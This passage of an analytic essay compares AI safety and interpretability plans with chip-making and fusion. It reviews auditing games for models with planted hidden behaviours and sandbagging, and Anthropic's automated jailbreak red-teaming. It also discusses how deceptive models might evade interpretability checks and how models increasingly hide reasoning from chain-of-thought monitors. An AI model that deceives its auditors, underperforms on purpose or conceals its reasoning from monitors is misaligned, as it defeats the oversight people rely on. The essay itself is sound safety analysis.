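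*AuditBench* is a large modern version. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or fictional documents about it, and used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these options produced 56 models. An AI auditor examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

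The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model under test then continued as plain text. Interpretability tools helped most with models that had learned from fictional documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate for those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

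Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the AI auditor. The auditor sometimes hardly used the tool, failed to separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. A better auditor might get more out of the same tools. The auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, far from the strongest model available by late 2026.

Anthropic has also tested parts of its own auditing process on models that its researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

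| Models under audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle misaligned trait | Human investigators | Found the trait and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | Automated tests of behaviour | Found 7 of 10 oddities |
| Four subtly misaligned Claude Sonnet 4 models | Automated tests, then a brief human review | Rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
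| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs and two harmless models | A person working with an AI auditor | Found all three and flagged neither harmless model |

These results are good for Anthropic's audits but are weaker evidence for interpretability, because much of the detection relied on what the models did and wrote. Only the Haiku 3.5 model had a trait that its makers had worked hard to conceal. All the models were also weaker than the ones Anthropic was releasing by then.

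*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded contest in which auditors tried to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests to hide what they could do. The contest had only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often the methods would work. Several interpretability tools looked promising, but only in analyses done after the contest, when knowing the answers made the test much easier.

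Even a perfect score in games like these would not complete level 4, which also requires the auditor to be right when it concludes that a property is absent. In most of the games, the auditor knows that there is something to find, and *AuditBench* gives it ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces than natural ones, which could be why the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had done well in auditing games but not in their study.

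Level 5 combines levels 2 and 4. At this level, researchers could watch any important property develop, such as a goal or a piece of knowledge, and explain what in the training caused it. Nobody is close to this. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw modest declines on two tests of knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons and could not explain them. It did not think the model was underperforming on purpose. A level 5 tool would have shown what had changed and why. Anthropic also expects particular trouble catching narrow bad behaviours that someone has planted by tampering with the training data.

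At level 6, developers could train a model on the results of whole-model checks and still trust those checks afterwards. Hubinger calls this the tipping point where solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, comes within reach. At lower levels, developers can use the tools to find problems but not to reliably fix them. At level 6, developers who knew what properties a safe model should have could train those properties into every part of it, provided the model never became deceptive.

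That condition seems to leave out the most dangerous case, but Hubinger suggests a way around it. Developers could look for something a model needs before it can become deceptive, and use training to keep the model from acquiring it. For example, a model that fakes good behaviour now to get its way later has to plan ahead. If developers could guarantee that it plans only a short way ahead, it might never start deceiving them, and they would not need tools that work on a deceptive model.

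The plan fails if a model can become deceptive without the property that the plan removes. Hubinger notes that a model with short-term goals might still cooperate with later versions of itself. No experiment has yet shown that level 6 can work, because it depends on tools that keep working through training, and nobody has such tools even for parts of a model.

### Deceptive models: levels 7 and 8

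At level 7, researchers could detect deception as it developed, even if the model was trying to evade them. Hubinger thinks this is harder than level 6 because a deceptive model is a more capable opponent than gradient descent, the usual training process. Gradient descent takes small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow, but a deceptive model could plan. Without understanding the tools in detail, it could decide to behave well until something very unusual happened, and to think about deception as rarely as possible. Hubinger compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. He admits that gradient descent has some advantages, including direct access to the model's internals and much more computing power.

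The most encouraging evidence comes from natural language autoencoders. According to the technology site Noqta, their descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an unstated suspicion of being tested in about 16% of tests involving destructive actions with code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If the tool had been reporting suspicion at random, these rates should have been similar, so it was probably detecting something real that nobody could have learned from the model's writing.

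Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that AI auditors with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. According to Noqta, auditors with the tool identified the model's hidden motives only 12–15% of the time, but those without it did so less than 3% of the time.

These experiments only partly test level 7, because a model that researchers have trained to keep a secret is different from one that understands its training and decides to manipulate it. Nobody has a confirmed, full-strength example of the second kind to practise on, and if a model had deceived everyone, nobody would know to use it as an example.

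Anthropic's own judgment is a useful check, since few outsiders know as much about its models. In February 2026 it wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment from those alone. It thought its interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 would likely have caught misaligned goals that were active in many kinds of situations, but it did not think the work would catch goals that appeared only in situations it had not studied. Because the work could miss those goals, it is well short of level 7.

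Level 8 would let developers find deception and train it away. Hubinger calls it the "holy grail" because developers could then get any kind of model they could specify, and would only have to decide which kind they wanted. There are no level 8 results to assess yet. When a reader suggested that preventing deception would be enough, Hubinger agreed and said level 6 should suffice.

### Does understanding the parts lead to checking the whole?

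Another reader of the tree objected that checking a whole model needs a fundamentally different approach, so progress on parts mostly doesn't help with it. On this view, researchers should first learn to identify sections of a network that affect the rest only through a narrow channel. They could then rule out hidden interactions, which they can't do by studying one component at a time.

Hubinger argued for starting with the parts of a model because researchers who don't know what real understanding of a component looks like can easily fool themselves about the whole. They could also, in principle, keep explaining parts until none were left, but he expected it to be easier to use level 3 tools to train models to be transparent throughout.

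Another suggestion was to train an AI system to imitate human interpretability researchers and run it over the entire network. The automated annotation of attribution graphs is a step towards this idea, which sounded speculative in 2022. But researchers can only demonstrate how to explain the parts of a network they already understand. If the remaining parts are harder in some new way, the system will do worst on the parts researchers most need it to explain.

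The evidence so far favours the objection, though not decisively. Tools for explaining parts of a model have improved a great deal since 2022, but researchers' ability to show that something is absent from a model has hardly improved. Supporters of the tree can reply that level 1 is still incomplete, so nobody has yet tried to build on a finished version.

### Do new models undo old progress?

The tree represents interpretability as a single technology, but model designs keep changing. One reader pointed out that researchers could probably reach level 6 quickly for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but that this might not help with large language models. If researchers have to start over with each new design, they need to climb the whole tree before the design changes again.

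In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports a more hopeful theory, in which very simple models are easy to interpret but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly. Still stronger models form clearer concepts, so they are easier to interpret. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where a more advanced network was more interpretable than an older one. He expected the trend to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts might stay clear but become alien to people.

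The methods have carried over between models quite well. Researchers have applied similar tools to Claude, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and automation makes it easier to repeat the work for each new release. But these models all have broadly similar designs, so this is little evidence of how well the methods would work on a radically new one. Particular findings carry over less well than methods, because a map of one model's features does not describe its successor.

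In its documentation for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also found the model's written reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. This finding doesn't contradict Olah's theory, because it concerns text rather than activations, but auditors use both text and activations.

### What would count as solving a level?

Hubinger conceded that it was "very unclear" what it would mean to really solve a level. He drew each level as either solved or unsolved, but expected researchers to solve parts of several levels in varying orders. He still thought higher levels depended on lower ones, in the sense that progress on the lower levels would speed up work on the higher ones.

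That is reasonable for someone deciding what to research, but it makes the tree hard to score. "Most" of the "important" parts of "most" models is so vague that two experts could look at the same attribution graphs and disagree about whether level 1 was 10% or 60% complete. None of the eight levels is strictly a milestone. Anthropic has since set itself goals with dates, which are easier to check.

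Auditing games could supply the missing definitions. A version of level 4 could require auditors to find 95% of planted properties, with false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models, when neither they nor the tools' builders had seen the models before. Passing this test would not prove that the tools worked on natural behaviours or on every possible property, but it is a test that tools can fail, and current tools clearly do.

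### Has the order held?

Nobody has completed any of the levels, so the order in which they will be completed is still untested. Partial progress hasn't followed the numbering. Work on level 4 has produced large experiments with measurable success rates, while work on level 3, which Hubinger considered the most likely route to level 4, has mostly shown tools failing unpredictably. He had allowed for this, since he thought researchers could make progress on level 4 without finishing the first three, and he even recommended aiming for it directly. Because the tree is so flexible, this outcome is only weak evidence for or against it.

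Natural language autoencoders are a more serious challenge to the dependencies. They help auditors find a model's hidden motives even though nobody has explained, component by component, how the model produces those motives. If such tools keep improving, researchers might get much of level 4 without most of level 1. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools sometimes misled the systems using them. An auditor who cannot trace a tool's description back to the model's workings has no good way to tell when the description is wrong. Hubinger thought level 1 would prevent this kind of mistake.

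The tree also leaves out the methods that auditors rely on most, because Hubinger mapped only transparency. The best tools in *AuditBench* worked without access to a model's internals. Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe combined interpretability with behavioural tests, experience with similar models and evidence that the model was too unreliable to hide a goal consistently. Chipmakers similarly coped with delays to a new lithography tool by using their old ones differently. Some interpretability researchers have moved to less ambitious goals that fit this approach of making do with existing methods.

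Chipmakers' workaround lasted until the new tool was ready, but the one for AI safety may not last as long. Anthropic's argument depended partly on the model's limited capabilities, and the company warned that it could not use the same reasoning for all future models. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 later in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

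## How have dated plans for AI safety work turned out so far?

Hubinger's tech tree has no dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published dated plans. OpenAI gave up its most ambitious one within a year. Anthropic's latest plan is much less ambitious. Several of its target dates have now passed, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic met each of those goals.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, the team planned to work out how to build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use that system to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured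 by July 2023, spread over the four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved the team into the company's wider research. A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised.

The four years don't end until July 2027, but nobody is working towards that date under the original plan. Like the 1998 date for a fusion reactor, it depended on resources that never came, so it was never tested.

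OpenAI's promise was also harder to check than the 1976 fusion plan. ERDA's planners had budgeted a sum for every year, so anyone could see by 1985 that funding from Congress was far behind the plan. OpenAI named only a total for four years, so it could provide very little in the first year and still say it was on track. The 20% also applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, which would have become a shrinking share of its total as it bought more chips.

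### Dates for automated researchers

OpenAI still plans to use AI to do the research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025): an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Although these were targets, a writer for The Information described them as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

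On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as an AI system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Altman's post had not defined the term, so readers in 2025 could not have said what would count as missing the goal.

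The supporting data show that OpenAI's researchers rely on these systems. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. But in more than half of the cases where the AI systems succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once. The systems also did very little high-level planning. This fits OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision too. The systems are a long way from the researcher promised for 2028, which *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes as setting its own research questions.

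OpenAI met this target on time, but the target was for AI capabilities, not safety. The company says an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. If so, the tool the Superalignment team needed for its first step is now due in March 2028, eight months after the team's deadline for the whole project.

OpenAI has set a date for such a researcher but none for the safeguards it would need, so outsiders can plan around only the first. The company admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. According to Kahn, Pachocki went further in an essay published at the same time, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

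### Interpretability by 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the best-known date for interpretability in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable, MRI-like way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

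The two statements describe similar achievements, but the first is a target and the second is closer to a forecast. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so anyone who quotes only "2027" is using a date at least three years earlier than Amodei was willing to bet on.

The target is also hard to score. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and Amodei did not say what share of problems counts as "most" or how anyone would know about problems the tools missed. If the deadline is January 1, 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss it. Even the best tools in *AuditBench* often missed the hidden behaviour, and they did not use the model's internals. Anthropic would need a large improvement in a single year to meet the target by the end of 2027, which is unlikely but not impossible given how much of the work AI systems can now do.

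In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still said that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is more modest and much easier to check. It launched in February 2026 with eight goals, due between April 2026 and July 2027. When Anthropic completes, drops or substantially changes a goal, it moves the original wording to a public archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

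The table shows the goals Anthropic had closed by October 19, 2026. The third and fourth are follow-up projects it added in April, after choosing its long-term security work.

| Goal | Due | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two started by April 2 |
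| Study what an extremely secure, isolated working environment would need | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | None given | Broadly done by September 30 |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Done, under a looser name |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None given | Framework dated June 2026 |
| Make alignment checks more complete and systematic ("Upholding Claude's Constitution") | October 1, 2026 | Moderate for some parts, high for others | Partly met, then retired on October 19 |
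| Automate the search for ways around safeguards ("World-class internal red-teaming") | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Three of the February goals were still open. Anthropic wants to automate its investigations of attacks by January 1, 2027. By the same date it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. The third goal is a long list of security improvements, due on July 1, 2027.

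Anthropic moved the date of only one project, its study of an isolated environment. The study was meant to find out how the company could work on networks cut off from the outside world, in case the best-resourced attackers tried to steal or alter its models. Anthropic originally allowed six weeks to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timing. Ten days before the deadline, it added four and a half months, not because of an unexpected technical problem but because it wanted the same people to work on the broader security improvements first. The study took six months in total.

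Anthropic's view of the technology changed even faster than its schedule. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some of its models in isolation "in the near future". It had done little on physical security, which was part of the original idea, but had gone further than planned on the software.

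The other security project was a way to verify that an output came from a particular model, which would reveal whether an intruder had altered the model. The prototype was ready on time and runs on Anthropic's live systems. The company now calls this "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. That may well be right, but verification is a lower standard than proof, so the new name makes the goal easier to meet.

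### The goal that finished early

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these safeguards. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method of red-teaming, or attacking its own system to find weaknesses, that would be at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders together. It had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal, because this was "a research problem and progress may be hard to predict".

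The work finished 87 days early. The test used eight questions that outsiders had tried to get answered between April and September 2026. It ran each one on three generations of classifiers, giving 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

This is the roadmap's most impressive result, since Anthropic set the standard before it knew how well the method would work. But the 24 comparisons are not independent, because a trick that works against one generation of classifiers may also work against the next. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic tested only the biological safeguards. It also compared its system with only the best human entry each time, and hundreds of people might collectively find a wider range of jailbreaks than those entries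 show. Anthropic has so far published only a short summary, though it plans a longer account.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

The roadmap's only alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal's several parts had different outcomes.

Anthropic kept the public version of the document up to date, as promised. The 90-day limit for updating it originally started with any relevant internal update, but in July the company had changed this so that the limit starts only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it also gives the company more time.

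A second part was to check a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, but this one was meant to catch only serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is little evidence about conflicts Claude would miss.

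Anthropic also wanted to use interpretability to learn something about its models that behavioural tests could not reveal. It reports that the safety documentation for all its recent models now includes interpretability evidence. This shows that the company uses the methods, but not how often they reveal something that behavioural tests miss.

The clearest shortfall was in testing Anthropic's own alignment assessments. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, for example by checking whether its auditors could catch models that it had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Of all the work in the roadmap, this comes closest to testing whether oversight would catch a deceptive model. It isn't clear that Anthropic expected to struggle with this part, because it had expressed high confidence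 in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did.

Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after it was due, saying it wanted to think about which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to keep updating the Constitution in the meantime, but the October roadmap has no dated goal under alignment. The central records of AI development should help catch misbehaving models, but they can't replace tests of whether the alignment checks work.

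The timing matters because Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. The October roadmap still says Anthropic expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by then, even though the goal that covered them is gone.

### What the score is worth

By October 19, six of the seven items in the table had come due. Anthropic had met four of them by their original dates, if April 2 counts as meeting an April 1 deadline. The total rises to five if we use the revised date for the isolated environment.

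The red-teaming goal was met early, but it should not be counted until it is due in January. Lehmann recommends this rule to avoid a bias towards early successes. Two other goals due the same day are unfinished, so counting only the red-teaming goal now would make the roadmap look too successful.

The score also depends heavily on easy goals. Three of the four that Anthropic met on time were writing a report, publishing policy proposals and deciding which projects to start. These were probably worth doing, but they didn't require any discoveries. Of the three goals that involved building or testing something, one was met on time, one was late and one fell short. Adding the red-teaming goal would make it two out of four.

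The engineering goals did better than the alignment goal, as one might expect if alignment is harder to schedule. But there was only one alignment goal, and its wording may explain part of the difference. It is fairly easy to tell whether an automated attacker beats the best human entry. Anthropic never said how much testing would count as thorough, which made the alignment goal easy to fall short of and hard to declare finished.

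The record is also too short to show whether Anthropic's confidence was well judged. The company gave no percentages and stated its confidence in only four of the seven items. The two it was highly confident about were finished no more than a day late. That is encouraging, but both were due within six weeks and were largely under its control.

All of the closed goals had horizons of about ten and a half months or less. Over such a short period, a company knows roughly who will be working on what, and can often pick goals it already has a method for, as Anthropic did for red-teaming. Meeting these goals mostly shows that the company can manage projects. It gives very little reason to trust a date several years away for a technique that nobody has invented, such as a reliable way to detect deception in a model that is hiding it.

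Anthropic also chose the goals, worded them and graded itself, and it withholds some details for security reasons. Outsiders review some of its other safety claims and do not always agree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was not grading the roadmap, but its finding is a reason not to take Anthropic's own grades as final. Anthropic plans to have an outside expert review its reports on much of this work once its models can automate research on a large scale.

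Anthropic does make its changes visible by keeping the old wording next to the new, and it admits that it did less alignment testing than it intended. Without this archive, outsiders would have a much harder time finding the faults described above. For the fusion company Helion, by contrast, Neuhauser had to compare old versions of its website to discover that it had softened its promises.

### Goals that the company can change

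Anthropic presents these dates as goals rather than forecasts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that requires the roadmap, calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious but achievable, and hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function". Safety work often needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities, so managers may keep postponing it unless there is a public deadline.

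This is a sensible reason to publish a target, and the chip industry used shared dates in a similar way. It is hard to tell whether it worked here, because Anthropic might have automated its red-teaming just as quickly without an announcement. After finishing the report on customer data, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure. It also moved people off the isolated environment project despite the deadline, although they went to work on another goal on the same roadmap.

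Anthropic's main evidence for the approach is its own experience preparing a set of stronger protections, called ASL-3, which it credits to earlier versions of its policy. But those versions were stricter, because they committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The earlier success may not carry over, since a deadline that delays a product puts much more pressure on a company than one it can move with a note on a web page.

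The current policy dropped that commitment. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, gave a more worrying explanation. He told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI capabilities (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

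Anthropic's policy gives a serious argument for flexibility about pausing unilaterally, but that argument doesn't explain why the roadmap's goals need to be changeable. The policy argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. But Anthropic says it expects to achieve its plans as a company regardless of what anyone else does, and a rival's new model doesn't justify doing less testing of its own alignment checks.

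The better argument for changeable goals is that people learn as they work. A rigid plan would have kept Anthropic running a data check that found nothing new. The company says it will try to avoid lowering its goals simply because it can't carry them out. But a company can nearly always give another reason, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it is the real one. Anthropic's explanation for retiring the alignment goal might be sincere, but the company retired it after the deadline with part of the work undone.

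Companies can also do more than they promised. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The roadmap's dated goals didn't call for this. The pause gives unfinished safety work more time, which may matter more than any of the dates, but nobody reading the roadmap in February could have counted on it.

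## Is safety research more like chip-making or like fusion?

A planner has to use another field's track record to judge how plans for safety techniques might turn out over five or ten years. The choice of field matters because chip features shrank roughly on schedule, while fusion power is decades late.

The plans that met their target dates tended to have an agreed measure of progress, a known next step, steady funding, cheap and fast experiments, and success criteria that anyone could check.

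| Feature | Shrinking chip features | Sequencing the human genome | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of progress | Half-pitch | Letters of DNA read | Q, the ratio of energy out to energy in |
| Known next step | Usually | Yes | Often not |
| Steady funding | Yes, from chip sales | Yes | Not for US magnetic fusion, but yes for NIF |
| Cheap, fast experiments | Expensive, but with a new generation every two or three years | Yes | No, because a new machine takes many years |
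| Success that anyone can check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fusion had a good measure of progress and a clear test of success, but its dates still slipped, so those two features aren't enough to keep a plan on schedule. Money isn't enough either, since NIF was well funded and still took three times as long as planned to reach ignition. Fusion differed most clearly from chip-making in that physicists often didn't know how to take the next step, and each attempt took years. A handful of cases can't prove any of this, and a different set of features might explain the same history equally well.

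### Cheap experiments, uncertain money

Safety researchers can often test an idea within an hour, whereas a fusion programme may get one attempt per decade with a large machine. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested roughly 150 methods for reducing each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The *AuditBench* experiments involved more than 11,000 audits.

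This advantage may shrink. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Funding is less secure than the low cost of experiments would suggest. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, and Anthropic postponed one project on its Frontier Safety Roadmap so that the same people could work on another. But a field with cheap experiments can survive a cut. A university group can keep studying small models after a company loses interest, whereas nobody could build the reactors in the 1976 fusion plan without money from Congress. This doesn't apply to work on the newest models, which outsiders can study in depth only if the developer lets them.

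### What to measure and what to do next

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question. A person or a second AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The definition is clear enough, but researchers have not agreed on how to quantify monitorability.

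*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares two candidate measures of monitorability across 12 models. The first is how well a second AI system can predict facts about a model's answer from its reasoning alone, such as whether a hint influenced it. The second is how well the model follows instructions about what to write in its reasoning, because a model with good control over that text could make it misleading. The relationship between the two measures depended on which instruction and which test the researchers used. If both tracked monitorability, models with more control should consistently have scored lower on the first measure.

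*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes several measures rather than one. It divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator, so that a failure can be traced to the first condition that was not met. Chipmakers made a similar change when they dropped the word "node" and listed each dimension separately. If developers published the indicators for every new model, outsiders would have trends to extrapolate. Interpretability researchers also have measures, such as the share of hidden behaviours that an auditor finds, but a score on one set of test models does little to predict the score on another.

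Researchers also disagree about what to try next. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI system. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only strong preferences.

Some of the disagreement had trivial causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, but some was about whether a technique would work at all. The proposals may also have been too similar in quality to rank easily. Still, it is hard to imagine chip engineers in 2001 splitting almost evenly on whether to pursue finer lines.

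The next step is much clearer for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues studied ten behaviours, including sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Of the methods their AI agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used variants of one established training method. The agents improved on existing techniques without needing to invent a new kind.

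### When nobody can check the result

An engineer can measure a chip's half-pitch under a microscope, and a physicist can measure the energy a fusion reaction releases. Parts of safety research are just as easy to check. An attempt to get past a model's safeguards either produces the forbidden answer or doesn't, and Anthropic finished automating its search for such attacks early.

Progress on the hardest parts of safety research is hard to measure. Baig and colleagues write that progress on many safety questions "cannot be evaluated with verifiable rewards". Their examples include forecasting the risks from future AI systems and detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. UK AISI still lists benchmarks for scalable oversight among the things researchers need to build. Scalable oversight means rewarding a model for the right behaviour even when people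 can't efficiently judge that behaviour.

Whether safety research resembles chip-making or fusion depends on the technique. Reducing a failure that a benchmark already measures is a lot like shrinking chip features, because researchers have a known method, a number to improve and quick experiments. Detecting a deceptive model is more like fusion, because researchers don't know which approach will work. Unlike fusion physicists, they also may not be able to tell when they have succeeded.

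### Techniques that stop working

Silicon behaved the same way in 2020 as in 1992, but AI models keep changing, so a safety technique can become less effective even if no one made a mistake.

Reading a model's chain of thought is the best-documented example. A model that needs to write down its steps, as most people need paper for long multiplication, leaves a record for others to check. If it can solve the problem without writing them down, the reasoning that mattered may never appear in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended more research on this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

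*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. One test used maths problems to measure how much a model could do without written working. According to the news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

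Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Nine months later, UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网, they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't show how often models do it without instructions in ordinary use.

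UK AISI had warned of this decline in its May 2026 report on oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that some properties weakened "faster than we anticipated". After seven months, the forecast had proved right about the direction of the change but had underestimated its speed.

The cause is closely tied to what makes models better. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures its errors, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their steps down. Later training that rewards good answers, and training on text produced by other models, can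 increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect but expect this kind of monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

Developers can't easily avoid this, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. Design changes can also add sudden jumps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before the model writes a word. An outsider extrapolating from earlier models could not have anticipated that choice.

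Ordinary roadmaps have no way to show that a milestone can be lost after it is reached. Suppose a safety plan in 2025 marked chain-of-thought monitoring as ready and expected a replacement in 2029. If the monitoring stopped being reliable in 2027, the plan would leave a two-year gap even if the replacement arrived on time. When EUV was late, chipmakers kept using their old tools. UK AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so AI developers may not have a similar fallback.

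Researchers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, which could teach it to hide things. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces another part of the problem to rewards that don't match what developers want, and reports a first attempt to mitigate it.

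These results make the decline look less inevitable, though it is unclear how much they would help with a model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down. For now, agents often work on tasks that would take a person a day or more, well beyond the 40-minute problems, so they have to write down a good deal of their reasoning. UK AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

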